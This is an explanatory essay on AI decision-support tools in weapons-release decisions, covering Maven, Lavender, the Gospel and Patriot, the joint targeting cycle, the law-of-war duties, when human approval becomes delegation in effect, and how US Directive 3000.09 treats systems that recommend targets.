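# AI decision support for weapons release and the requirement of human judgement

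## How a weapon comes to be released and where AI enters

A weapons-release decision is an authorised person's decision to use a weapon against a particular target at a particular time. Armed forces now prepare many of these decisions with AI decision support, which is software that uses machine learning or language models to find, rank or assess targets, or to recommend actions, for a person who then decides. A well-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that humans make the decisions and that AI makes no lethal ones, Lyngaas reported for CNN in May 2026 (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*).

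Several people usually share the decision to release a weapon. Often days apart, they settle what the target is, whether the law permits an attack on it, how many civilians the attack may hurt and which weapon to use. The person who finally releases the weapon works within the limits they have set.

### A planned strike on a building

US forces choose and attack targets through a process called the joint targeting cycle. It starts from the commander's objectives and moves through developing and ranking targets, analysing which weapons and forces could deal with them, the commander's decision, planning and flying the missions, and assessing the results. For targets that turn up too late for the day's plan, the U.S. Air Force's targeting manual, *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, sets out a compressed sequence within that cycle: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These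 six steps are informally called the kill chain. According to the manual, planned and short-notice targeting differ only in timing, so the six steps can also describe a strike planned days ahead. Suppose the target is a house that enemy officers use as a command post, with a school down the street.

In the find step, analysts identify the house in intelligence from satellites, drones and intercepts. The commander's priorities determine what they look for. Targeteers, specialists in analysing targets, then ask what the house does for the enemy, since under the manual no target matters merely because it exists.

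The fix step confirms that the house is what the analysts think it is and establishes its exact location. Intelligence agencies outside the targeting staff check the evidence. The house itself is easy to identify, but its use as a command post has to be inferred. According to the manual, working out a target's function can take a good deal of speculation.

A building does not move, so tracking it mostly means watching for changes, such as the officers leaving or a family coming back. Staff keep re-checking the target until someone strikes it or takes it off the list.

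Most of the deliberation happens in the target step. The staff decide what effect they want, choose a weapon and an aim point, and check the house against two lists. The no-strike list holds places that the law protects, such as hospitals and churches, and the restricted list holds places that need special approval before a strike. Because of the school, the target's file may rule out the aim points nearest to it or allow only certain munitions there. Collateral damage analysts estimate the harm to civilians and recommend ways to reduce it. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) syllabus, these analysts qualify in a five-day course. Military lawyers, called judge advocates, review the target against the law and the rules of engagement. They advise, but the manual leaves the final choice to commanders and operators.

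The house then goes on a ranked list. The joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, or a deputy who has been given that power, approves the list in full or in part. Approval leads to a tasking order, with which the air commander passes engagement authority (the manual's term for release authority) to the aircrew. In the engage step, someone confirms again that the target is hostile, and the crew release the weapon. In the assess step, analysts compare the result with what the planners wanted. A first damage report normally follows within a day of the information coming in, but judging the effect on the enemy's wider system can take months.

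So the commander and the crew can both truthfully say that they decided, the commander to attack this house and the crew to release the weapon at that moment. But by take-off, others have settled most of what would make the release right or wrong. The crew's part is to notice if something has changed and, if so, to hold fire.

Rules of engagement add a layer of command policy. They may be stricter than the law of war but never looser. They can reserve decisions on some kinds of target for a higher commander, forbid a particular weapon, or set conditions for its use. For the most sensitive targets, release authority can be held above the joint force commander.

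### Three legal duties

The principle of distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It applies first at the fix step, when the staff decide what the house is, and again at the engage step, when somebody confirms it.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This duty applies at the target step, where the harm estimate and the value of the target are considered together. The harm estimate can be a number, but the military advantage is not measured in the same unit. The U.S. Air Force manual instructs commanders to weigh the two and gives no formula for converting one into the other.

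Precautions is the duty to take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. Lyngaas describes it as the commander's responsibility to minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible. It is not one of the manual's five basic principles of the law of war, although much of the procedure above implements it. The duty applies throughout the cycle. It can mean checking the target again in the fix step, choosing a smaller bomb or a later time in the target step, and calling off the attack in the engage step.

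A great deal hangs on "feasible", and what is feasible depends on the time available.

### Days, minutes, one minute

The staff have plenty of time to plan a strike on the house. A tasking order usually covers 24 hours of flying and takes them 72 to 96 hours to prepare. About five orders are in different stages at once.

Now suppose the target is a missile launcher on a truck, which a drone has just spotted leaving a shed. The steps are the same, but according to the U.S. Air Force manual they may have to be finished in minutes, so staff run them in parallel. Commanders delegate release authority to whichever command post has the best information about the situation and a direct link to the weapon's operator, and a pilot may need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. If the drone that found the truck is itself armed, finding and fixing can happen almost together,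 and the attack can follow without a lengthy approval. According to the manual, planners working this quickly give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and the nearest aircraft may carry the wrong munition. Both problems raise the risk of civilian harm, which a commander has to weigh against the risk of letting the launcher escape.

Defence against an incoming missile leaves even less time. A course presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for its Al Samoud, and defenders have only the time that remains after they detect the missile. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and shot it down. The inquiry findings published by the UK government state that the Patriot crew had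 about one minute to decide whether to fire.

Patriot can run in a semi-automatic mode, in which the crew decide whether to fire, or an automatic mode, in which it fires without waiting for them. *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a paper on a Patriot software fault, explains that the crew define beforehand which areas the battery will defend, and that in automatic mode the system starts engagements by those rules. For instance, it can ignore a missile heading for open water. In this mode, people exercise judgement almost entirely through the settings. Bad settings can do harm even when a crew member still makes the final choice. The inquiry found that the criteria in Patriot's computer for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too loose and contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

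### What the software does at each step

Computers were part of the targeting cycle long before machine learning was. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision support systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on hand-built decision trees. With machine learning, developers train the software on large amounts of data instead of writing out the rules.

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a wider programme that the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Project Maven also produces models that recognise objects in images, and the Maven Smart System is the platform on which people use those models' output. Palantir, a data-integration company, is the platform's main builder. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest public description of the platform.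 CSIS infers from Palantir's growth claims that the platform has roughly 80,000 users.

It takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has estimated that before such tools his people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, which explains why so much of the system is built to collect and combine data.

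The operator sees a map with the sources laid over it. In the find step, a yellow box appears around anything a vision model has recognised in a live video feed or satellite image. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes a Maven tool that searches whole images for objects in this way, for both planned and short-notice strikes. In the fix step, the operator can view what other sensors have recorded at the same spot and accept or reject the model's label. In the track step, language models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

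At the target step, the software makes recommendations as well as displaying information. Once the operator picks a detection, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or launchers for the strike, and the operator can compare them on time to strike, distance and fuel. Ranking targets has larger consequences than ranking weapons, since it shapes what commanders consider first, but there is less public information about it. Lyngaas's sources say that AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude, sifted the data in the Iran war and flagged potential targets for commanders.

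Maven displays the locations of civilian populations on the same screen. The six baseline capabilities that CSIS lists from Palantir's documentation do not include estimating the civilian harm from a particular strike, though the list is not exhaustive. The U.S. Air Force manual prescribes a separate collateral damage program for those estimates.

In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensor feeds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through exercises, describes the last steps slightly differently. In its account, the software sends a request up the chain of command for approval and stores the damage assessment after the strike. The two accounts are consistent if the person ordering the strike on the screen holds release authority.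 The system can tailor its display and data to each user's role.

The operator must check the label, choose among the options, and obtain or give approval. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army, 2026) reported that instructors were developing a standard eight-hour operator course. The software does not require an operator to spend long on any one box, and proponents consider the speed of the process one of its main advantages.

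### A label and a score, or a paragraph

Wood and colleagues complain that people arguing about military "AI" lump together systems with quite different faults. Within Maven, the most important difference is between image classifiers and language models.

An image classifier takes in pixels and puts out a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.87". An object detector also draws a box around the object. Somebody sets a threshold, and the screen shows a box wherever the score exceeds it. With a lower threshold, the model misses fewer missile launchers but boxes more ordinary trucks. The score is easy to misread as the probability that the box is right, which it may not be. In an invented example, an area holds 10,000 trucks, of which 100 are missile launchers. The model finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly boxes 2 per cent of the other 9,900 trucks. It has classified about 98 per cent of the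 trucks correctly, but the operator sees 90 correct boxes and 198 wrong ones, so fewer than one box in three marks a launcher. Something like this happens whenever real targets are rare.

Testers can measure these errors by running the model on images for which they know the answer and recording the misses and false alarms. The rates hold only while new images resemble the test images. Probasco recounts that soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. A model can recognise a building or a vehicle from its appearance, but the picture may not show whether officers are running a battle from the front room, and better training will not change that.

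A language model takes in text and produces text, such as a summary, an answer or a plan. Maven uses language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Users can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, or set up assistants that draw on their organisation's information. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of features that were still planned, an analyst asked an assistant about battlefield conditions and received proposed courses of action.

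This kind of model can produce a statement that appears in none of its sources, omit the one report that would have changed the conclusion, or build a sensible plan on a false premise. The prose will read equally well in every case. Rewording a question may also produce a different plan. Errors are harder to count because there is no established correct plan to compare against. Checking the output also takes more work. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the image, but checking a paragraph requires going back to the documents behind it, including any that the paragraph does not mention.

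The two kinds of model are also used together. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which an AI assistant received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. If a detection is wrong, the mistake can reach the commander as a statement of fact in a recommendation, without the score of 0.6.

### Where decision support stops

CSIS and Probasco describe a process in which a person orders or approves each strike. This separates Maven from an autonomous weapon system, which US policy defines as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Patriot in automatic mode fits that description. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs both types and requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment".

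Decision support and autonomous weapons may use the same underlying model. A model that draws a yellow box around an object for an analyst could also steer a munition towards whatever is in the box. Wood and colleagues discuss AI that takes over the last stretch of an attack when a weapon has lost contact with its operator. With decision support, a person comes between the model's label and the weapon's release, but the definitions set no minimum for what that person has to do.

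## When supporting a decision becomes making it

If an officer approves every target the software proposes without looking at any of them, the officer's judgement plays no part in what happens, even though the officer's approval still comes between the machine's label and the weapon.

A person delegates a weapons-release decision to a machine when the machine's output, rather than the person's own assessment of the target, determines the result. Delegation in form happens when rules or settings hand over the decision, as when a Patriot crew switch to automatic mode. Delegation in effect happens when a person still approves each attack but the machine's output determines the result. The test is whether the person's approval could change if the facts were different but the output stayed the same. Suppose the software labels a bread truck as a missile launcher. The officer is still deciding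 if they have a fair chance of noticing the error, but has delegated the decision if they would approve the attack regardless.

A release decision has several parts, and a person can delegate one and keep the others. An officer might accept the software's identification of a man as a fighter without questioning it, yet still work out carefully how many people share his house. Delegation is not always wrong. A crew with one minute to stop a missile may do better to leave the firing to the machine.

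### From displaying data to acting alone

Between a plain display and a weapon that acts alone lie several arrangements, each of which leaves the person less to decide.

| What the system does | What the person still decides |
|---|---|
| Displays the data | What the data mean, what the target is, and whether, when and how to attack |
| Filters what the person sees | The same questions, but only on the evidence that gets through |
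| Ranks targets or options | Which to take up, and how far down the list to look |
| Recommends one option | Whether to accept it or look for another |
| Acts after approval | Yes or no |
| Acts unless vetoed | Whether to stop it in the time available |
| Acts alone | Beforehand, whether to switch it on, where, for how long and against what |

One system can work at several of these steps, as Maven does when it filters detections by score and ranks aircraft for a strike.

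A system with a human in the loop uses force only after a person approves. A system with a human on the loop uses force unless the person supervising it stops it. The two arrangements differ most when the person does nothing. If the officer is distracted or has lost the radio link, the attack goes ahead only in the system with a human on the loop.

Filtering can settle a case as surely as a recommendation can, even though it comes near the top of the table and looks harmless. Suppose drones have spent 40 hours filming the house that enemy officers use as a command post. The software passes on the clips that show the officers' cars. It gives a low score to a clip of a family carrying bags in through the back door, and that clip stays in the archive. The officer deciding on the strike studies everything on the screen for half an hour, reasons well and approves it. The officer could have disagreed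 with a recommendation, but can't question the filtering of a clip they have never seen.

Ranking has a similar effect when the list is long. If it holds 300 targets and the staff have time for only 20, the other 280 are in effect filtered out. Wood and colleagues add that the way software frames a choice can itself undermine careful judgement. Some filters are easier to inspect than others, though. Palantir says its MetaConstellation, which Wood and colleagues also describe, can alert operators when data meet conditions the operators set themselves. Operators can read these conditions and see what they leave out, whereas a filter that a model has learned from data has no rule they can read.

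### Four tests of an approval

The table describes only formal arrangements. It cannot show whether an operator has in effect delegated the decision to the system, because the operator clicks the same "approve" button after ten minutes of study or none. Four tests help to detect such delegation.

The officer needs information that is independent of the machine's output. The image on which the software draws a yellow box qualifies, but a summary that the same software wrote from the same data does not. If a database ties a phone to the wrong man, the records of his movements and calls and his score will all contain the same mistake, so an officer who consults all three has consulted only one source.

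Officers must also have enough time to use the information. An armed force can measure how long a proper check takes and how long its officers spend on one.

Rules can give officers the authority to refuse a recommendation, but how readily they use it depends on the work and pressure that refusing brings. Officers will probably refuse less often if they must justify every refusal in writing but never an approval, or if their superiors keep asking for more targets.

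The last test is whether the officer refuses wrong targets more often than right ones. An officer with enough information, time and authority may still approve targets too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Records of refusals help, but the count alone can mislead. A month without refusals could mean that the officer was careless or that the system made no errors, and an officer who refused one target in ten at random would change outcomes without exercising any judgement.

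### Sixty recommendations an hour

An officer can pass these tests on some targets and fail them on the rest. In a hypothetical case, a system sends one officer 60 recommendations an hour, 6 of which are wrong. Checking one properly takes ten minutes, so the officer can check 6 an hour, picked at random, and the other 54 go through unchecked.

On average, 0.6 of the 6 checked targets are wrong. A proper check catches 80 per cent of errors, so the officer catches 0.48 wrong targets an hour, or about one every two hours, and approves the remaining 5.52. The machine's output has therefore determined the result for nine targets in ten, even though the officer has not been careless.

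Three changes would help, to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Wrong targets per hour | Caught | Approved anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, 6 of 60 checked at random | 6 | 0.48 | 5.52 |
| Ten officers, all 60 checked | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| One officer, only 6 recommendations an hour | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| One officer checks the 6 most doubtful of 60, half of them wrong | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Each extra officer catches another 0.48 errors an hour, and ten officers can check every recommendation. Cutting the flow to 6 recommendations an hour lets far fewer errors through, although the officer catches no more of them. It also loses about 49 correct recommendations an hour, which a commander under attack may not accept. A rule against approving unchecked targets has the same effect and loses the same number of correct recommendations.

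Aiming the checks at doubtful cases takes the least work, provided that the system's scores are some guide to its errors. If they are no guide, the officer is back to catching 0.48. Even if the scores are good, these checks will miss a wrong target with a high score.

The officer could also look at all 60 for a minute each. This would catch more errors than checking 6 carefully if a one-minute look caught more than 8 per cent of errors. The share caught would depend on the kind of error. A short look may show that a supposed launcher is a bus, but will not show that a phone has changed hands.

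### Lavender and the Gospel

The most detailed allegations that decisions were in effect delegated to AI concern two systems the Israeli military used in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender rates people. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the war. They said that Lavender scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked 37,000 people.

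Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. Developers train such a model on people they already suspect and on a much larger group whose status they do not know, and the model picks out members of the larger group who resemble the suspects. Since the data contain no confirmed civilians, somebody has to check a sample by hand to find out how many civilians the model wrongly marks.

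According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and judged 90 per cent of the identifications correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists wholesale, and from then on nobody had to look at the raw intelligence behind a junior suspect's score. B., a senior officer, said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, confirming from the voice that it was a man.

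This check changed some outcomes, because it removed women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but it could not catch a man marked by mistake. B. said that most of the mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man. A check for a male voice would miss all of these. In the invented example, the catch rate for such errors would fall from 80 per cent to zero, and extending the same check from 20 seconds to ten minutes would not raise it.

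The officers also described pressure to approve targets from superiors who demanded more of them. B. said that on days when targets ran out, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Another source recalled adding about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. A human made that major decision, but it concerned the supply of targets rather than any of the 1,200 people individually.

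Others have since repeated the 10 per cent error rate with more confidence than its origin justifies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarianism, lists it as Lavender's margin of error. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that it came from sources describing an internal assessment, without an independent audit. If the sample held 300 people, the true rate could be from about 7 to 13 per cent by chance alone. The rate also applies only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that when officers lowered the threshold or defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system brought up police and civil defence workers. The error rate probably rose as a result. Multiplying 10 per cent by 37,000 gives 3,700 people wrongly marked, but that figure is a rough estimate, and the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the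 list.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a June 2024 statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and says that inclusion in it is never enough to make a person a target. Under its procedures, an analyst independently examines what the tools suggest, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

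Human Rights Watch, a critic of both tools, agrees that they are not autonomous weapons and that a human separately decides on each attack. There is therefore little dispute that humans formally make the decision. Whether they delegate it in effect is harder to judge, because the IDF's statement sets out what the rules require but gives no review times, error rates or share of suggestions that analysts reject. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on a Washington Post report, says that recommendations enter a "target bank" if they survive an analyst's vetting, which implies that some do not. The number that fail would be more useful for judging this than any description of the procedure.

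The rules also leave some doubt about how independent the examination is. For the Gospel, the analyst considers each suggestion in light of the sources behind it and adds other sources where relevant. An analyst could follow that rule and still reread the faulty record that produced the suggestion.

Later inquiries have explained how the tools work better than how the military used them. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) places Lavender at an early stage of the kill chain, where everyone above the chosen score becomes a target for later steps. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far officers combined them with other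 intelligence.

The military's investigations have focused on individual incidents. Daily Sabah's *Israel opens first criminal probes into troops' Gaza killings* reports that by August 2026 the military had reviewed 150 incidents and decided five cases. It opened criminal investigations into the killings of a five-year-old girl with her family and of 15 paramedics, and declined to open any into three attacks that killed aid workers. Investigators in such cases may never examine how officers reviewed Lavender's output.

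If the six officers described the practice accurately, the military in effect delegated to Lavender the question of whether a junior suspect was a militant. People still set the threshold and chose to bomb junior members at home, and B. said that permission still depended on examining the likely harm to civilians. The officers' testimony is better evidence of what happened in practice than a written procedure is, and some of them described their own conduct unflatteringly. But there are only six of them, all anonymous, and the review logs that could confirm or refute their account are not public.

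The evidence on the Gospel is thinner. GRIP (2025), a research institute, gives the best-known figure of up to 100 targets a day, compared with the 50 or so a year that human analysts used to identify. GreatReporter traces the figure to Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, who was talking about the May 2021 operation and counting targets produced, not strikes. People could review 100 targets a day, but the figure doesn't show how long each review took. Thirteen analysts could spend an hour on each target and finish in an eight-hour shift, while one person spending 20 seconds on each would finish in 33 minutes.

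### Commanders who approve in advance or follow an analyst

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, urged caution about blaming the software. He said in The National (2024) that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because people had the wrong rules. Commanders can decide a great deal before any target appears.

Suppose a commander approves in advance an attack on any mobile missile launcher found in a stretch of empty desert during the next six hours. She has decided on the kind of target, the place and the period, and has judged that few civilians are likely to be there. She has left open whether a particular object is a launcher. If a pilot decides that, the commander has delegated the decision to a person, which is ordinary command. If a weapon's software identifies the object as a launcher and fires, she has formally delegated the decision to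 a machine. If software labels the object and an operator approves, the four tests apply to the operator.

How much of the decision a commander hands over depends on how precisely the target class describes its members. A sensor may recognise a missile launcher, which is a physical object, but calling someone a "Hamas operative" requires a judgement about that person. One of Abraham's sources wondered whether the term covered someone who helped Hamas without drawing a salary. A commander who approves an attack on everyone in that class leaves most of the decision to the person or system that applies the label.

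She also cannot settle proportionality for the whole class, because the expected harm depends on who is in the house that night. Two of Abraham's sources alleged that the army nonetheless set a fixed allowance in the first weeks of the war, of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. The IDF says its procedures require an assessment of each strike and do not permit strikes by category. If the allegation is true, it supports Omand, because people chose the number and did not need a machine to apply it. Their fault would be that they judged proportionality before they had the facts it should depend on.

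Suppose a commander approves whatever her best analyst recommends. She has no other information, spends a minute on each case and has not refused one in a year. She fails the same tests as an officer who rubber-stamps software, and she too has in effect delegated the decision. But she has delegated it to a person, so human judgement has still gone into each individual target. She can ask the analyst for his reasons, and he can raise a doubt she had not thought to ask about. A court can try him if he breaks the law of war. He also works slowly enough that his mistakes come a few at a time, whereas a single flaw in a model can affect thousands of targets.

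None of this means the analyst is more accurate than the machine. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and he may have been right. But that is a reason for delegating the decision to the machine, and giving it means accepting that the decision was delegated.

A commander who trusts the analyst also assumes that the analyst has checked the target. The IDF's procedure involves an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander. If each independently caught 80 per cent of errors, fewer than one in a hundred wrong targets would get past all three. If the officer and the commander simply follow the analyst, 20 in a hundred would get past. If the analyst has copied the software's label, all three have left the identification to the software, even if the commander believes she is relying on a colleague.

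## The American requirement of appropriate human judgement

US policy does not require a person to approve each use of a weapon. Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on the subject, regulates the design of weapons instead. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another version.

### What the design must allow

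The central requirement of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text, is that designers build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That sentence concerns what a weapon's design allows, so a weapon can satisfy it even if the officer using it exercises hardly any judgement. The judgement can also come from a commander who decided hours earlier where to send the weapon and against what targets. The person at the console does not have to repeat that judgement for each shot.

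The word "appropriate" does not set a minimum either. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, draws on a US government paper of August 2018 that calls it "a flexible term". The paper says the right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. The primer adds that human judgement means people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they control it manually. It also notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

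Suppose a commander approves attacks on missile launchers in the desert and sends a weapon that finds one and fires without further human approval. A Pentagon reviewer could judge her advance approval appropriate for the desert but inappropriate for a town, and the Pentagon's directive has no formula for checking either conclusion.

Other provisions are more exact. The weapon must finish an attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement.

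The directive also requires the people who authorise, direct or carry out an attack to act with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. This duty does apply at the moment of release, but it is no clearer than the central sentence about how much checking is enough.

The Pentagon also accepts some risk of unintended attacks. The directive's glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing such attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The drafters evidently wanted to rule out a stricter reading, under which the best weapon would be one that never fired.

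### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if the weapon selects the target and semi-autonomous if an operator does. Weapons with a human on the loop, which the directive calls operator-supervised, count as autonomous. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select individual targets or "specific target groups".

The 2012 edition used the term "human operators" in places, including a passage that the Federation of American Scientists reproduced. The corresponding passage in the 2023 edition has only "operators", but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so an AI agent cannot be the operator who selects targets.

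A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a class, such as a model of tank. A missile fired at three launchers that an operator has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous. A weapon that searches a desert for launchers is autonomous, even if a commander chose launchers as the class of target.

In a semi-autonomous system, the operator must keep control of the decision to select targets. The machine may do almost everything else, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, bringing them to the operator's attention, prioritising the selected ones, timing the shot and guiding the weapon in.

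The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. It does not describe what an operator has to do to select one, so on the face of it even an officer who clicks "approve" without looking has selected the target. The directive addresses decisions formally delegated to a system, but it can miss those delegated only in practice, when an operator approves whatever the system recommends.

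Officials also classify a weapon by how its designers intend it to work, before any unit has used it in war. Later use could still matter under one provision, which requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or field, to make sure that, without specific approval, nobody uses a weapon in a way that falls outside the categories exempt from senior review. If a unit approves every target without looking at it, one could argue that it is using a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one. That is an inference from the wording, though, and the directive gives commanders no way to tell when a unit has reached that point.

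### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

An autonomous weapon system normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

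Before development, the reviewers check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement, and that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they need evidence from demonstrations. At this stage they could ask how long operators take to make a decision and how many planted errors the operators catch, though the directive does not require this.

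An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This matters for machine learning because developers may retrain a model many times during a weapon's life.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review.

| Exempt weapon | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | It has no mode in which its designers intend it to act as an autonomous weapon |
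| Autonomous weapon defending a crewed platform or an installation with people in it | An operator supervises it, and it engages only materiel (equipment) to stop an urgent or massed attack |
| Autonomous weapon defending deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | An operator supervises it, and it engages only materiel |
| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force | It acts only against materiel |

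These weapons still have to meet the design requirement and pass testing and legal review.

The exemption for crewed platforms and installations makes sense because missile defence crews may have only a minute to decide. It appears to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode that guards an occupied base under a crew that can stop it. But the exemption depends on what a weapon is meant to engage, and a weapon designed to engage only materiel can still kill people if it or its crew misidentifies the target. In 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a crewed Tornado aircraft for a missile.

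In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who conduct it. The waiver does not cover the central design requirement. According to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory, Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The Pentagon may put part of the notice in a classified annex.

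None of this shows the public how reviewers apply the word "appropriate". Nine months after the reissue, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons in the review process. The law does, however, require the defence secretary to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Members of the congressional committees may therefore know what level of judgement has satisfied the reviewers.

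The 2023 edition was not much stricter in substance. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart, a working group to advise on reviews and a set of ethical principles for AI, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Advocates and experts told the outlet that the additions would help weapons developers navigate the process. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that a Pentagon official said, on the day of the reissue, that AI was likely to play a growing role in a range of systems.

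### Software that recommends a target

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". On a narrow reading, this exempts a program that ranks targets on a screen at headquarters, no matter how heavily an officer relies on it, because the program itself does not fire a weapon.

The directive's 2023 text requires rigorous testing of any AI inside a weapon system, including a test of whether developers can quickly reprogram it on new data. It has no equivalent requirement for AI that stays outside the weapon and supplies its targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* overstates the gap when it reports that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it.

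A broader reading starts from the definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the research institute CSIS, argues that software therefore already meets the definition if it can choose targets and command the munitions that strike them. CSIS admits that people still apply the category to the drone or missile rather than the software, and it wants the Pentagon to include such software explicitly.

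The directive's wording gives some support to this reading. It counts bringing targets to an operator's attention among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon system, and a recommender does that. It also requires weapons to rely on "technologies and data sources" that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, and software that supplies a missile's targets looks much like a data source. Much then depends on what the term "weapon system" covers, which the directive leaves to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms.

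The two readings lead to different conclusions in a simple case. Suppose an operator controls a missile that homes in on whatever vehicle the operator selects. A separate program searches drone video for missile launchers and lists them on the operator's screen. One click sends the chosen vehicle's position and image to the missile.

If only the missile counts as the weapon system, testers fire it at vehicles that operators have selected. Suppose it hits 95 out of 100 and passes. The directive would not have required testers to check the program's list. If the program errs as often as the classifier in the earlier invented example, about two in three of the vehicles it lists are ordinary trucks, and the missile would hit those just as accurately.

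If the decision-support program also counts as part of the weapon system, the services must test the whole chain in realistic conditions, including the screen and the operators. They would then have a good chance of finding out that the system misidentifies trucks before the error harmed people living near an enemy.

On either reading, however, the missile is exempt from the senior review because a person still selects each target. Broadening the directive's definition to include decision support would subject AI recommenders to tests and design standards, but probably wouldn't require the three officials to decide on every one.

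Changing one setting could make the missile launch at the top vehicle on the list unless the operator stops it within ten seconds. The combined system would then plainly be autonomous, with a human on the loop. But if the directive is read narrowly, so that only the missile counts as the system, it has no category for this case. The missile is no longer semi-autonomous, because no person selected the target, but it does not select targets itself either.

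| Arrangement | Only the missile counts | Missile and program count together |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks a vehicle from the list | Tests of the missile alone; no senior review | Tests of the whole chain; no senior review |
| The missile launches unless the operator stops it | Fits neither definition | Autonomous; senior review, unless a defensive exemption applies |

The broader reading is the better one for a program tied this closely to a missile. Otherwise, a manufacturer could avoid the review by moving the target-selection software from the missile to a laptop. The case is weaker for a general platform such as Maven, which has many uses besides strikes. An official could reasonably deny that the whole platform is part of each missile it helps to aim.

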